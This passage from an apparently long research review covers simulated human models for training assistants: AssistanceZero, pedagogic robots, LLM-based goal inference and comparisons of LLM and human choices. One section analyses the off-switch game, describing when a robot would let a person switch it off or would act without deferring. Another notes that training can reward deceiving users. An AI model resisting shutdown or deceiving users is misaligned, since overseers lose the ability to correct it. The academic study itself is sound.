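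Adding search to imitation models made their predictions more accurate in Jacob and colleagues' experiments with chess and Go. The share of correctly predicted moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional Go players. The hybrids also played much better, and some won over 90% of games against the imitation models. In chess, accuracy improved more for stronger players, which fits the idea that they plan further ahead. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) builds on this by varying λ to simulate players of different skill levels.

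In Minecraft, by contrast, planning made the predictions slightly less accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three settings. The one closest to pure imitation had a cross entropy of 1.91 but completed only 65% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. The one with the most planning completed 82%, but its cross entropy was 2.28. They chose the middle setting, which had a cross entropy of 1.98 and completed 75%.

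They then trained an assistant with each of the eight builders and tested it with all eight. The hybrids produced the best assistants overall, and the PPO and AlphaZero builders produced the worst. So the human model that best predicted individual actions was not the best to train with.

The likely reason is that the hybrid has both an explicit reward and habits learned from data. Suppose the assistant builds a wall one block too high, and the recordings contain nothing similar. The imitation model has no habit to follow, so it may leave the mistake alone. The hybrid's planner can calculate that removing the block earns a point, so the simulated person removes it, and the assistant can learn what a correction means. A pure reward maximizer would also remove the block. But no person builds in the order or at the speed that it does, so its assistant learns to read signals that people do not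 give.

The test partners were the same eight simulated builders, three of which were hybrids. This weakens the comparison, since an assistant trained with a hybrid might have done well partly because it was tested with similar partners.

### The test with real builders

Only the AssistanceZero assistant trained with the best hybrid worked with real people. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human, in varying order. Nobody told them what kind of assistant they had.

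Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The AssistanceZero assistant also let them finish the house with significantly fewer block actions than when they worked alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke the other misplaced ones.

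The imitation-trained assistant is meant to resemble a chatbot that has had only the first stages of training. It first learned, without seeing the blueprint, to predict a simulated builder's moves in 10,000 games, then learned to copy the expert helper in the recordings. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings, but they had only nine recorded sessions with a helper for the assistant to copy. More recordings might have made it a stronger competitor.

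The study therefore shows that an assistant can learn to help real people by training with a simulated person based on 18 recorded sessions. No assistant trained with the other human models was tested with real people, so the study does not show that the hybrid is better than those models for this purpose.

### What a fixed human model leaves out

In the assistance game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, the person is a player who can change strategy to suit the assistant. AssistanceZero instead fixes the rule by which the person acts and searches for the best assistant for that rule. The assistant becomes the only decision-maker, and the person becomes part of the environment, with a goal the assistant can't see. Fixing the person's rule makes the game much easier to solve, and it is the only reason a model learned from recordings can play the human's part.

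The simulated person can react to what the assistant does, such as by removing a misplaced block, but their rule for reacting stays the same however the assistant behaves. The hybrid plans as though the assistant will do nothing, so it never chooses an action because of what the assistant might learn from it. If people in the assisted sessions gave hints to their helper, the imitation part of the model may reproduce some of them, but those hints were meant for a human expert.

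Carroll and colleagues noticed the same limitation in Overcooked. During a game, people learned how their partner moved and got out of its way, but an agent trained with an imitated human that never adapts cannot learn to take advantage of this.

#### Teaching by acting

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models people who adapt by teaching. A person's behaviour is called pedagogic if they choose actions partly for what the robot can learn from them, and a robot is called pragmatic if it interprets the actions with that in mind. The modelled human is still a noisy optimizer, but it maximizes the value the pair will achieve together, which depends on what the robot comes to believe.

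In their example, a person wants soup, but the robot believes they want salad. The person waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A literal robot interprets the wait as the act of someone who thinks the robot already knows the recipe, so it does not infer that the person wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it does infer this. The person acts the same way in both cases, and only the robot's model of the human differs.

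With four recipes and a fairly rational simulated person (β = 5), the pragmatic robot and its teacher cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a person who ignored what the robot was learning. For a very erratic person (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%, because teaching helps little when most of the teacher's actions are noise. All of these people were simulated, and they taught exactly as the robot expected.

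#### When a robot wrongly expects teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, considered what happens if the robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching. For example, a robot that thinks walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden might see a person take the pavement. Someone who is not teaching takes the pavement every time if the grass is forbidden and half the time if it is allowed, so a literal robot, which assumes the person is not teaching, becomes 67% confident that the grass is forbidden. A teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, to show that it was, so a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes certain that it is forbidden. This certainty is unjustified if the person was just going for a walk.

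Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game with shared rewards, a pragmatic robot, which expects teaching, does no better with a person who is not teaching than a literal robot, which does not expect teaching, does with a person who is. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a person who does not teach, so a pragmatic robot can only do as well or worse with that person. A person who starts teaching does so to get better results from the literal robot, so the two do at least as well as they did without teaching.

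The same reasoning offers some reassurance about AssistanceZero, whose assistant is trained to suit a person who does not teach. If real people start out behaving like the human model and change only in ways that help, the person and the assistant should do at least as well together as in training. The first of these assumptions is the weak one.

Milli and Dragan also used demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people, some of whom knew that a learner would watch them. The literal robot inferred the reward slightly more accurately than the pragmatic one, even from people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant. People seem to vary in how much they teach, and this reduces a pragmatic robot's accuracy more than a literal one's. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. Milli and Dragan found that a human model that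 predicts better can lead to worse inference, as Steinhardt and Evans had argued.

### Recent work in which the human still chooses

Two papers from July 2026 are again about people who choose strategically. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how teaching solves their block-stacking problem. Shape A needs both remaining blocks on the side, and shape B needs one on the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. A robot that is more than two-thirds sure the goal is shape B will build it whatever the person does.

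Suppose the robot starts out 25% sure of A. If the person places a block on the side, a literal robot becomes 40% sure of A. If it also chooses its own moves with some noise (β = 1), it will then place its block on the side 40% of the time. If the person instead places a block on top, the robot becomes certain of B and places its own block on the side 88% of the time. The average scores for the pair are:

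| Person's move | If they want A | If they want B |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wanted B and was working alone would not care which block came first. With this robot, they should start with the top block, while someone who wants A should start on the side. A robot that has worked this out can treat a first move on the side as clear evidence that the person wants A, whatever it believed before.

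Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible strategies if every goal ends up with its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. Finding these strategies takes no more computation than solving the task with a known goal. They reply to Milli and Dragan that, even if the human model is inaccurate, a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. That seems right for someone who knows the signals, but someone who wants B and happens to start on the side would get A. The proof also assumes almost perfectly rational players, and the experiments only simulated this one small task.

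*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* lets both players learn. In each round the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both then see the reward. The two must develop a shared code, but their actions also affect the reward directly, so the most informative action may not be the most useful one. Even with ten preferences and ten actions per player, there are 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of strategies.

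The paper gives efficient algorithms that eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The shortfall per round shrinks roughly as T<sup>−1/4</sup> over T rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code for announcing strategy changes, halving it takes only four times as many.

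The proof works by having the human change strategy rarely while the assistant adapts quickly. AssistanceZero's fixed human can be seen as an extreme version of this, since an assistant can easily learn a strategy that never changes. But if that strategy gives the same signal for two different goals, no assistant can tell the goals apart, whereas a human who could learn would start giving them different signals. The human in these proofs learns by running a specified algorithm, so the results describe what two players could achieve, not what people do.

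### When an assistant should defer

The human model also affects whether an assistant lets people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +2 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −2. Acting immediately is worth 0.4 on average. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 1.2 if the person always decides correctly, because they allow the action when it is good and prevent it when it is bad. A robot that is unsure what the person wants therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

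If the person makes the right decision with probability *q*, waiting is worth 2*q* − 0.8, so it is better than acting only if *q* is above 0.6. For a robot that is 90% sure, *q* has to be above 0.9. In this example, the robot defers only if it thinks the person is more likely to be right than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

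They derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here Δ is how much better waiting is than taking the best alternative, π is the probability that the person allows the action, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decision depends strongly on the action's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stresses the balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

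A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, but that would also make it less useful.

A robot has no reason to defer to a person if its simulator of that person takes no goal as input. Suppose the simulator predicts, correctly, that people switch the robot off 30% of the time. If this prediction is the same whether the action is good or bad, the robot learns nothing about what the person wants from being switched off, and waiting only loses 30% of the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point about any model that treats the person as an ordinary part of the environment whose choices are random with fixed odds. Fixing the human's policy does not cause this problem by itself. AssistanceZero's simulated builder is fixed, but it removes blocks because they are wrong, so its corrections carry information about the goal.

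How much an assistant defers to people also depends on how competent its human model makes them look. The assistant would learn to overrule people too often if the simulator exaggerated their mistakes, and to obey when it should not if the simulator understated them.

### From building houses to chatting

Laidlaw and colleagues end by proposing to train chat assistants in the same way. The actions are messages, and the state is the conversation so far. Each goal is a written description of a task that someone might want to do, taken from a large collection. A language model plays the human, prompted with the task and possibly trained further on real conversations. The assistant does not see the task. When the conversation ends, another language model judges whether the assistant completed it.

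They expect such an assistant to ask clarifying questions, because its score depends on the whole conversation and the task may be too complex to explain in one or two messages. They also expect it to have less reason to deceive people. Current methods often reward a response that a person likes, even if the person is mistaken about it. Here, fooling the simulated user would not help if the judge could see from the task description that the work was not done. In a version for programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass, some hidden from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user would not notice.

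Researchers have since trained assistants with language models as users, but this setup omits part of what worked in Minecraft. The prompt gives the simulated user a goal, and training on real conversations could supply habits, but no planner checks whether each message serves the goal. The simulated user might therefore write plausible messages but still drift from the task over a long conversation, much as the imitation model predicted single moves well but left the house unfinished. The reward is also less certain, because a judge can be wrong about whether a task is complete, whereas a program can count correct blocks exactly.

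## Inferring goals by asking a language model how a person would speak or act

A simulator that takes a goal in words can replace the noisy optimizer's exponential formula as the source of likelihoods for reward inference. An assistant can use the simulator this way without being trained on simulated conversations.

### Role-playing each goal

Ma and colleagues built a system of this kind, called GOOD, for a grocery-shopping assistant and a simulated household robot. They rejected the noisy optimizer because people can be biased or short-sighted, and may not know their own reward function. GOOD works in rounds:

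1. The list of candidate goals starts with one entry, the "Unspecified Goal", which stands for a person about whom the system assumes nothing.
2. The assistant asks a question and the user answers.
3. For each goal on the list, the system prompts a language model to role-play a person who wants it. It shows the model the conversation so far and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens (fragments of text) in the user's actual answer.
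4. Bayes' rule turns these totals into a probability for each goal.
5. If the Unspecified Goal comes out on top, a language model proposes new goals. Another prompt removes irrelevant ones, and a goal that stays at the bottom for several rounds also goes. The system then repeats steps 3 and 4 with the new list.
6. A language model chooses actions that suit the few most likely goals.

Suppose the list contains "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", and the user says "I'd like something sweet." If the model gives this sentence a probability of 0.004 when it simulates someone who wants cocoa and 0.0002 when it simulates someone who wants noodles, even odds become 20 to 1 in favor of cocoa, or a probability of about 95%. The example comes from Ma and colleagues, but the numbers are only illustrative. Both probabilities are small because either person could have said many other things, but only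 their ratio affects the odds.

This calculation relies on what the model has learned from text about how people with various wishes talk. It doesn't assume that the user is an optimizer, so the user's sentence need not be a good way of getting cocoa. The model's input also includes the earlier conversation, so repetition should count as little extra evidence, because someone who has already asked for something sweet is likely to confirm it whichever goal the model is simulating.

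The evidence that GOOD works is thin. Ma and colleagues tested its inference step on multiple-choice science questions. They had a language model write four paraphrases of each of the five answers, treated the 20 paraphrases as goals, and checked which one made the correct answer most probable. Llama 3 8B picked a paraphrase of the correct answer 94.4% of the time, and the larger 70B version did so 88.3% of the time. But this test only required the models to recognize a reworded sentence, which is much easier than inferring what a person wants from what they say.

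In tests of the whole system, GPT-4o-mini played the users from written profiles, such as someone with a gluten allergy who wants a chocolate cake. People only rated the resulting shopping baskets and robot actions. They rated GOOD significantly higher than a version that directly asked a language model which goal was most likely, but not significantly higher than a version that kept no list of goals and just acted on the conversation.

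### Asking for an opinion instead

GOOD needs the probability of a sentence that the user wrote, but many commercial models provide probabilities only for text they generate. Several other systems therefore prompt the model for a judgment about what people do. This is a different use of a language model, because that judgment may not match the model's output when it simulates a person.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* applies this approach to actions. Its system, LAIP, has a language model write 20 hypotheses about a person's preferences and judge how likely each available action is under each hypothesis. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

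In one test, a simulated diner walks past a Chinese restaurant until they can see that a Japanese one is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. The sensible conclusion is that they like Japanese food best and Chinese food second. LAIP, using GPT-4o, assigned this hypothesis a probability of 48%, while GPT-4o assigned it 1% when asked directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner still turned back, LAIP assigned the same hypothesis 0.3%.

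In another example, a coworker's lunches are poor evidence of her tastes. The coworker, Alice, eats fast food in a small town that has nothing else, and plain food when she is ill. After four meals, LAIP assigned a 37% probability to her liking Thai or Indian food, which she did. Direct questioning assigned that only 5%, and gave 62% to her preferring comfort food or simple home cooking, or being on a tight budget. This is the same error made by the robot that misjudged which peanuts the shopper had noticed. A language model can avoid it because it can predict how limited options and illness affect people's choices.

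LAIP's calculation doesn't include an optimizer, but the paper evaluates LAIP against a model that does. In that model, diners take the shortest route to their favourite restaurant and move at random 1% of the time. With GPT-4o, LAIP's conclusions had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's. That is a good result if people behave like these diners, but the restaurant tests included no human participants. On the goal questions in a separate benchmark about someone searching an apartment, LAIP with GPT-4 answered 67.5% correctly, compared with 74.0% for people. When the searcher had a false belief, LAIP's score fell to 46.6%, while people scored 76.7%.

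*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem further. It asks a language model whether each link between what a person sees, believes, wants and does is likely or unlikely. The prompts include rules about how people behave. One rule is that people act on their beliefs, and that any action that does not fit those beliefs is "very unlikely" unless the person is trying to hinder someone.

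So the instruction restates the optimizer assumption in English, but without a β to set how often people make mistakes. If someone absent-mindedly opens the wrong cupboard, a model that follows the instruction will conclude that they thought the cup was in there. AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. But the benchmarks don't test for this error, because templates or programs generated their stories and the characters don't make absent-minded mistakes.

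*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person build something. The robot uses one language model prompt to predict what the person would do under each candidate goal, and another to compare those predictions with what the person did. It never computes the best plan for each goal.

### Relevance scores and clarifying questions

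*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) moves further from a likelihood. Its kitchen robot, BALI, uses both what a cook says and what the cook does. A language model scores how relevant each action is to each possible dish and stated preference, and the robot searches a few steps ahead for actions with high total scores. If it is unsure of the dish and has not interrupted recently, it asks a question, such as whether the cook wants something warm or chilled.

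BALI uses these relevance scores in place of the probability of each answer when it estimates which question would be most informative, even though relevance is not the same as probability. For example, salt is relevant to almost every soup, but a cook adds it perhaps once in 20 steps.

Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated trials, in which cooks followed one of 30 recipes that the robot did not know, and compared BALI with GOOD:

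| System | Right dish ranked first | Right dish in top three | Unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model choosing actions directly | 56% | 87% | 13.1 |
| GOOD | 57% | 90% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 58% | 98% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions | 75% | 99% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions and a larger model | 79% | 99% | 3.1 |

Without questions, BALI ranked the right dish first barely more often than GOOD did, but it wasted far fewer steps. Part of that advantage probably comes from watching the cook, since GOOD used only the conversation. Most of the improvement in the first column came from asking roughly two questions per meal.

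BALI does not assume that the cook is an optimizer, but the simulated cooks made no mistakes, so the trials could not show whether avoiding that assumption helps. The tests with people were three demonstrations with members of the research group.

### Keeping the formula for actions but not for words

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the noisy optimizer for one of its two kinds of evidence. Its robot learns from a person who nudges it and speaks at the same time, for example by turning the steering wheel and saying "Stay away from the cones!" The robot interprets the nudge using an exponential formula, on the assumption that people make corrections that improve the outcome but avoid large effort.

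For the words, Abi Nader and colleagues say that modelling how people choose what to say, given their preferences, is "not feasible". This is what GOOD tries to do by role-play. QuickLAP instead has a language model read the sentence and estimate how much the person wants each weight in the reward function to change, and how clearly they said so. For each weight, the update is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta+\frac{\sigma^2\,\Delta\Phi+\mu}{\Lambda\sigma^2+1}$$

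where ΔΦ is the change that the nudge made to the relevant feature, such as distance from the cones, and μ is the change in the weight that the language model read from the sentence. Λ measures how firmly the robot holds to its current estimate. The variance σ² is small when the language model is confident.

Suppose Λ is 1, ΔΦ is 0.5 and μ is 2. If the language model's estimate has high confidence (σ² = 0.1), the weight rises by 1.86, close to the 2 that the words suggest. If the estimate has low confidence (σ² = 10), the weight rises by 0.64, close to the 0.5 that the nudge alone would give. A wrong estimate with high confidence can therefore override the person's nudge.

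QuickLAP has the strongest tests with real people of the systems so far. In simulation, where scripted remarks closely matched the robot's features, using only the language part of the update worked about as well as using both parts. The same was true for 12 expert users who corrected a robot arm. But the scripted remarks made language look more reliable than it was for 15 non-experts in a driving simulator, where combining both parts gave significantly lower error than using either alone. These people said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the features exactly, and one said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle.

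The researchers could measure the error because they had shown all participants the behaviour to teach, so the participants had again taken their goals from someone else.

### Language models that write the optimizer

Another group of systems uses the language model to set up the problem and a planner to predict behaviour. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) have a language model read a description of a scene and write a small program that specifies the objects and rules, what the person can see, and which goals they might have. The noisy optimizer's formula then gives the probability of each action under each possible goal, and Bayes' rule is used to infer the person's goal from their actions. This method keeps the full optimizer assumption, but nobody has to write a new program by hand for every scene.

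They compared the results with human observers' judgements about animated figures. In one set of scenes, a student looks for a food truck, and in another an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages. The table gives correlations with the observers' average ratings:

| What observers judged | Full system | Same model and program, no planner | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
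| Student's desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Value of the packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Cost of the terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |

For the middle column, the language model read its own program and answered without running the inference. It did badly, so running the inference mattered as well as having the program. Models much stronger than o3 and the small model in this system now exist, and they might need the planner less.

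The explicit program also adapts correctly to new rules. In a maze game, a figure walks towards a key that opens a door on the way to gem B. When each key worked only once, observers thought the figure wanted B. When keys were reusable, the same walk fitted gem A equally well, and both the observers and the full system changed their answers. The other models compared still mostly gave B as the answer.

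These observers judged what someone else wanted, and nobody checked their answers against the wishes of a real person. The results show that people interpret animated figures as roughly rational, but not that people act that way. Liu and colleagues found that language models also interpret choices as roughly rational.

In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the language model an even smaller role. It translates sentences such as "The player thought that the blue key must be in box 3" into formal logic, and the researchers use a noisy-optimizer model to infer from the player's moves whether the sentences are true. They fitted a probability threshold for each expression of certainty to people's ratings. A player thinks something "might" be true if they give it a probability of at least 20%, and "must"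 be true if they give it at least 95%. The model's judgements correlated highly with people's. This fitting ties the meanings of a few words to human data, which the role-playing systems do not do for whole sentences.

### Goals missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, even if none of them fits. In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, the list contains cocoa and noodles, but the user asks for "something refreshing". Suppose someone who wants cocoa would say this with a probability of one in a million, and someone who wants noodles with a probability of one in ten million. Cocoa then gets 91% of the probability, although it is a poor explanation of the request.

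The Unspecified Goal entry is meant to detect this. If the model gives the sentence a probability of one in 100,000 when it simulates a person with no stated goal, that entry gets 90% of the probability and prompts the system to look for new goals. The noisy optimizer's formula lacks this useful check.

The check fails when a missing goal resembles a listed one. A user who wants iced tea might also say "something sweet". Wanting cocoa explains this remark better than having no goal does, so the system does not extend its list and makes cocoa. Later remarks may correct the mistake, but only if the user says something a person who wants cocoa would not.

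Lists written by language models can also contain the same goal more than once. If "cocoa", "hot chocolate" and "a warm chocolate drink" each start with the same probability as "iced tea", then cocoa starts out three times as likely as iced tea. Zhang and colleagues report that the language model may also estimate likelihoods inaccurately when several hypotheses are similar.

### How the wording of a goal can decide the answer

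A role-playing model's output depends on the style of its prompt as well as the meaning. Suppose a user writes casually, and the list describes one goal casually and the other formally. The casual description may make every token of a casual reply slightly more probable, whatever the reply is about.

As a hypothetical example, suppose one description adds 0.3 to the log-probability of each token for reasons of style, making each token 1.35 times as probable. Over a 20-token sentence, the additions total 6, which shifts the odds by a factor of e<sup>6</sup>, or about 400. Over 40 tokens, the factor is about 160,000. The actual evidence in the cocoa example shifted the odds by a factor of only 20.

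Dividing each total by the number of tokens would shrink the stylistic advantage to 1.35 to 1. But in a 20-token sentence it would also shrink the 20 to 1 of real evidence, most of which may come from the single word "sweet", to 1.16 to 1. It seems better to write all the goals in the same style, or to average over several wordings of each. Ma and colleagues' test with paraphrases does not show how large the problem is, because they counted an answer as correct if any of the four wordings of the right goal came first, however far apart the four were.

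Short, fixed answers avoid most of this. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses 20 Questions, in which a language model plays someone thinking of a particular thing and must reply "Yes" or "No". Style cannot build up over a one-word reply. But the method permanently discards any candidate under which an observed answer had a probability of 20% or less, so one eccentric answer from a real player could eliminate the right candidate.

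### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

When a well-calibrated system gives a goal 90% probability, that goal is right nine times in ten. The published tests of GOOD, LAIP, AutoToM and BALI mainly report accuracy or agreement with a reference model, neither of which establishes that a system is well calibrated. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that their language model's confidence is reasonably calibrated, and call explicit calibration an open challenge.

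AutoToM's design could even favour overconfidence. It chooses which beliefs, goals and earlier events to consider by how certain they make the answer, with a small penalty for complexity. In one story, a monkey damages a florist's roses while she isn't looking. The first version of the model is split 50–50 on whether she thinks they are fresh. After it considers that she is arranging them in a bouquet, it correctly becomes 97% sure that she does. But an addition that made it 97% sure of the wrong answer would have scored just as well.

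Larger models may not solve the problem. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) used Llama 3.1 models to estimate likelihoods, and accuracy rose only from 65% to 69% as the model grew from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. After further training on such tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model from the previous generation did about as well as the largest one. This training helped more with inferring goals than with inferring beliefs, apparently because it improved predictions of what a person would do next. These models are old, but the result suggests that training on data from the right setting can help more than using a larger model.

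Testing the likelihoods directly would require people whose goals are known. Researchers could give some people a reason to want cocoa and others a reason to want noodles, count how many in each group ask for something sweet, and compare these rates with the language model's likelihoods. Few people would use the same sentence, so researchers would have to group remarks by meaning or offer a fixed set of replies.

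Calibration matters most for an assistant that decides when to ask questions. BALI asks only when its uncertainty, as a share of the maximum possible, exceeds the penalty for interrupting. With two goals and odds of 400 to 1, that share is about 2.5%. An assistant that reached those odds through an accident of wording would therefore almost never ask the question that could have corrected it.

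## Choice experiments that compare language models with people

Choice experiments test simulators more directly than conversation does. People pick between gambles, hotel rooms or routes to work, and researchers give a language model the same options. They then fit the same formula to both sets of choices to estimate things such as how much risk the chooser tolerates, what they would pay for a better view, and how reliably they pick the option they value most. If a simulator is a good stand-in for people, the two sets of estimates should roughly match.

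### Predictions that are too rational

The choices13k data set contains answers from about 15,000 people to 13,006 choices between two gambles. A simple choice of this kind is between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used 9,831 of these choices to test five language models.

One rule for choosing between gambles is to always take the one with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would pick, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, while people's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48. When GPT-4o was prompted to choose as a participant would, instead of predicting a participant's choice, its choices had a correlation of 0.90.

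The format of the answers explains only a small part of the gap. GPT-4o gave one answer per gamble, while the human figure is the share of people who picked each option, and a share cannot match an all-or-nothing rule exactly. But when the models predicted the share directly, their correlations with expected value were only slightly lower.

Reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices from 0.48 to 0.61, but it also raised the average squared error for three of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested both ways. With reasoning, these models more often identified the option that most people favoured, but an all-or-nothing prediction has a large error when people split 60 to 40 on a gamble. GPT-4o also predicted what monkeys would choose, and those predictions were closer to the human data than its predictions about humans were.

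The same paper also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences, using an earlier psychology experiment by Jern and colleagues. Participants saw 47 choices that someone else had made between sets of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, giving up two other sweets for it is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and 0.87 in a version with electric shocks instead of sweets.

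People's rankings of the sweets had a correlation of 0.98 with a model that applies Bayes' rule to the noisy optimizer's formula. People interpret one another as noisy optimizers, although they do not choose that way themselves, and GPT-4o reproduced this interpretation. A developer who replaces the noisy optimizer with a prompted language model may therefore keep the same rationality assumption, but inside the simulator, where nobody can read or change β.

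People asked whether simulated behaviour looks realistic are unlikely to notice this, because they expect others to be rational too. Agreement with a rational reference model, such as LAIP's in the previous section, is weak evidence of realism for a similar reason.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

The models that Liu and colleagues tested are old, but their main result also holds for several later ones. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 language models with 360 people in the United States. They used three basic pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, whether the model had to explain its choice, and whether the chooser saw the probabilities or a list of past outcomes.

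The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with maximizing expected value at between 0.86 and 1, while those of conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated at below 0.5. People's choices correlated at only 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people depart most from expected value.

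Neither conversational models nor reasoning models imitated people well. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched people best, with a correlation of 0.42. Conversational models were less rational than reasoning models, but often in ways that people are not. For example, the order of the options and their framing as gains or losses affected these models more than they affected the human participants.

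Comparisons between open models of the same family suggest that training for mathematical reasoning separates the two groups. If so, some of the training that makes a model more capable also makes it less like the people it is meant to simulate, and a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will be a better simulator.

Tasks that involve learning show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues gave three standard psychological tests to five models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and to 360 people, most of them young students in China. In the first test, players learn by trial and error which of four decks of cards pay off in the long run. All five models did better than people. According to a learning model fitted to the choices, every language model had a higher learning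 rate than people and chose more consistently, and four of the five had stronger loss aversion.

In the second test, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet part of their score on the colour. With a split of 6 to 4, people typically bet about a quarter of their score, and more as the odds improved. O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the split. This is good play, because betting the maximum every time gives the highest expected score. But unlike a person's bets, theirs reveal almost nothing about how confident they are, so an assistant that practised with these models would have no reason to learn that a small bet signals doubt.

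The third test changes its rules without warning. People's mistakes were mostly random, while four of the five models erred mostly because they kept following the old rule for too long. Li and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o to act as people of different ages, genders and attitudes to risk, but its general pattern of choices stayed the same.

### The wrong risk aversion

Economists often summarize a person's attitude to risk with one number, *r*, using the formula

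$$U(x)=\frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

where *x* is a payoff and U is how much the person values it. At r = 0 the person cares only about the average payoff, and a higher *r* means more caution. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, estimated *r* from surveys in four cities. They then prompted GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, to play each respondent, given the person's city, age, gender, education and income.

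| City | Respondents | Real people | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

These differences are large in practice. One gamble in the Sydney survey paid either 0.5 or 20 with equal probability, an average of 10.25. According to the formula, someone with the real average *r* of 0.42 would give up this gamble for a guaranteed payment of about 7.3. Someone with GPT-4o's simulated *r* of 1.39 would give it up for 1.7, and someone with o1-mini's for 5.6. An assistant that relied on GPT-4o's simulation of Sydney residents would trade the gamble for a guaranteed 2 on their behalf, and most of them would probably object.

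Song and colleagues conclude that both models generally exaggerate caution, but o1-mini understated it in Hong Kong. It was less cautious than GPT-4o in all four cities, which fits the later finding that reasoning models lean towards expected value. In the other three cities, this brought it closer to the real people. The prompt may also have pushed the models towards expected value, because it told them to pay particular attention to differences in it.

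Writing the prompts in Chinese increased the error for both models in Hong Kong and Nanjing. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's estimate rose from 0.36 to 0.95, compared with 0.13 for the real respondents.

### The wrong consistency

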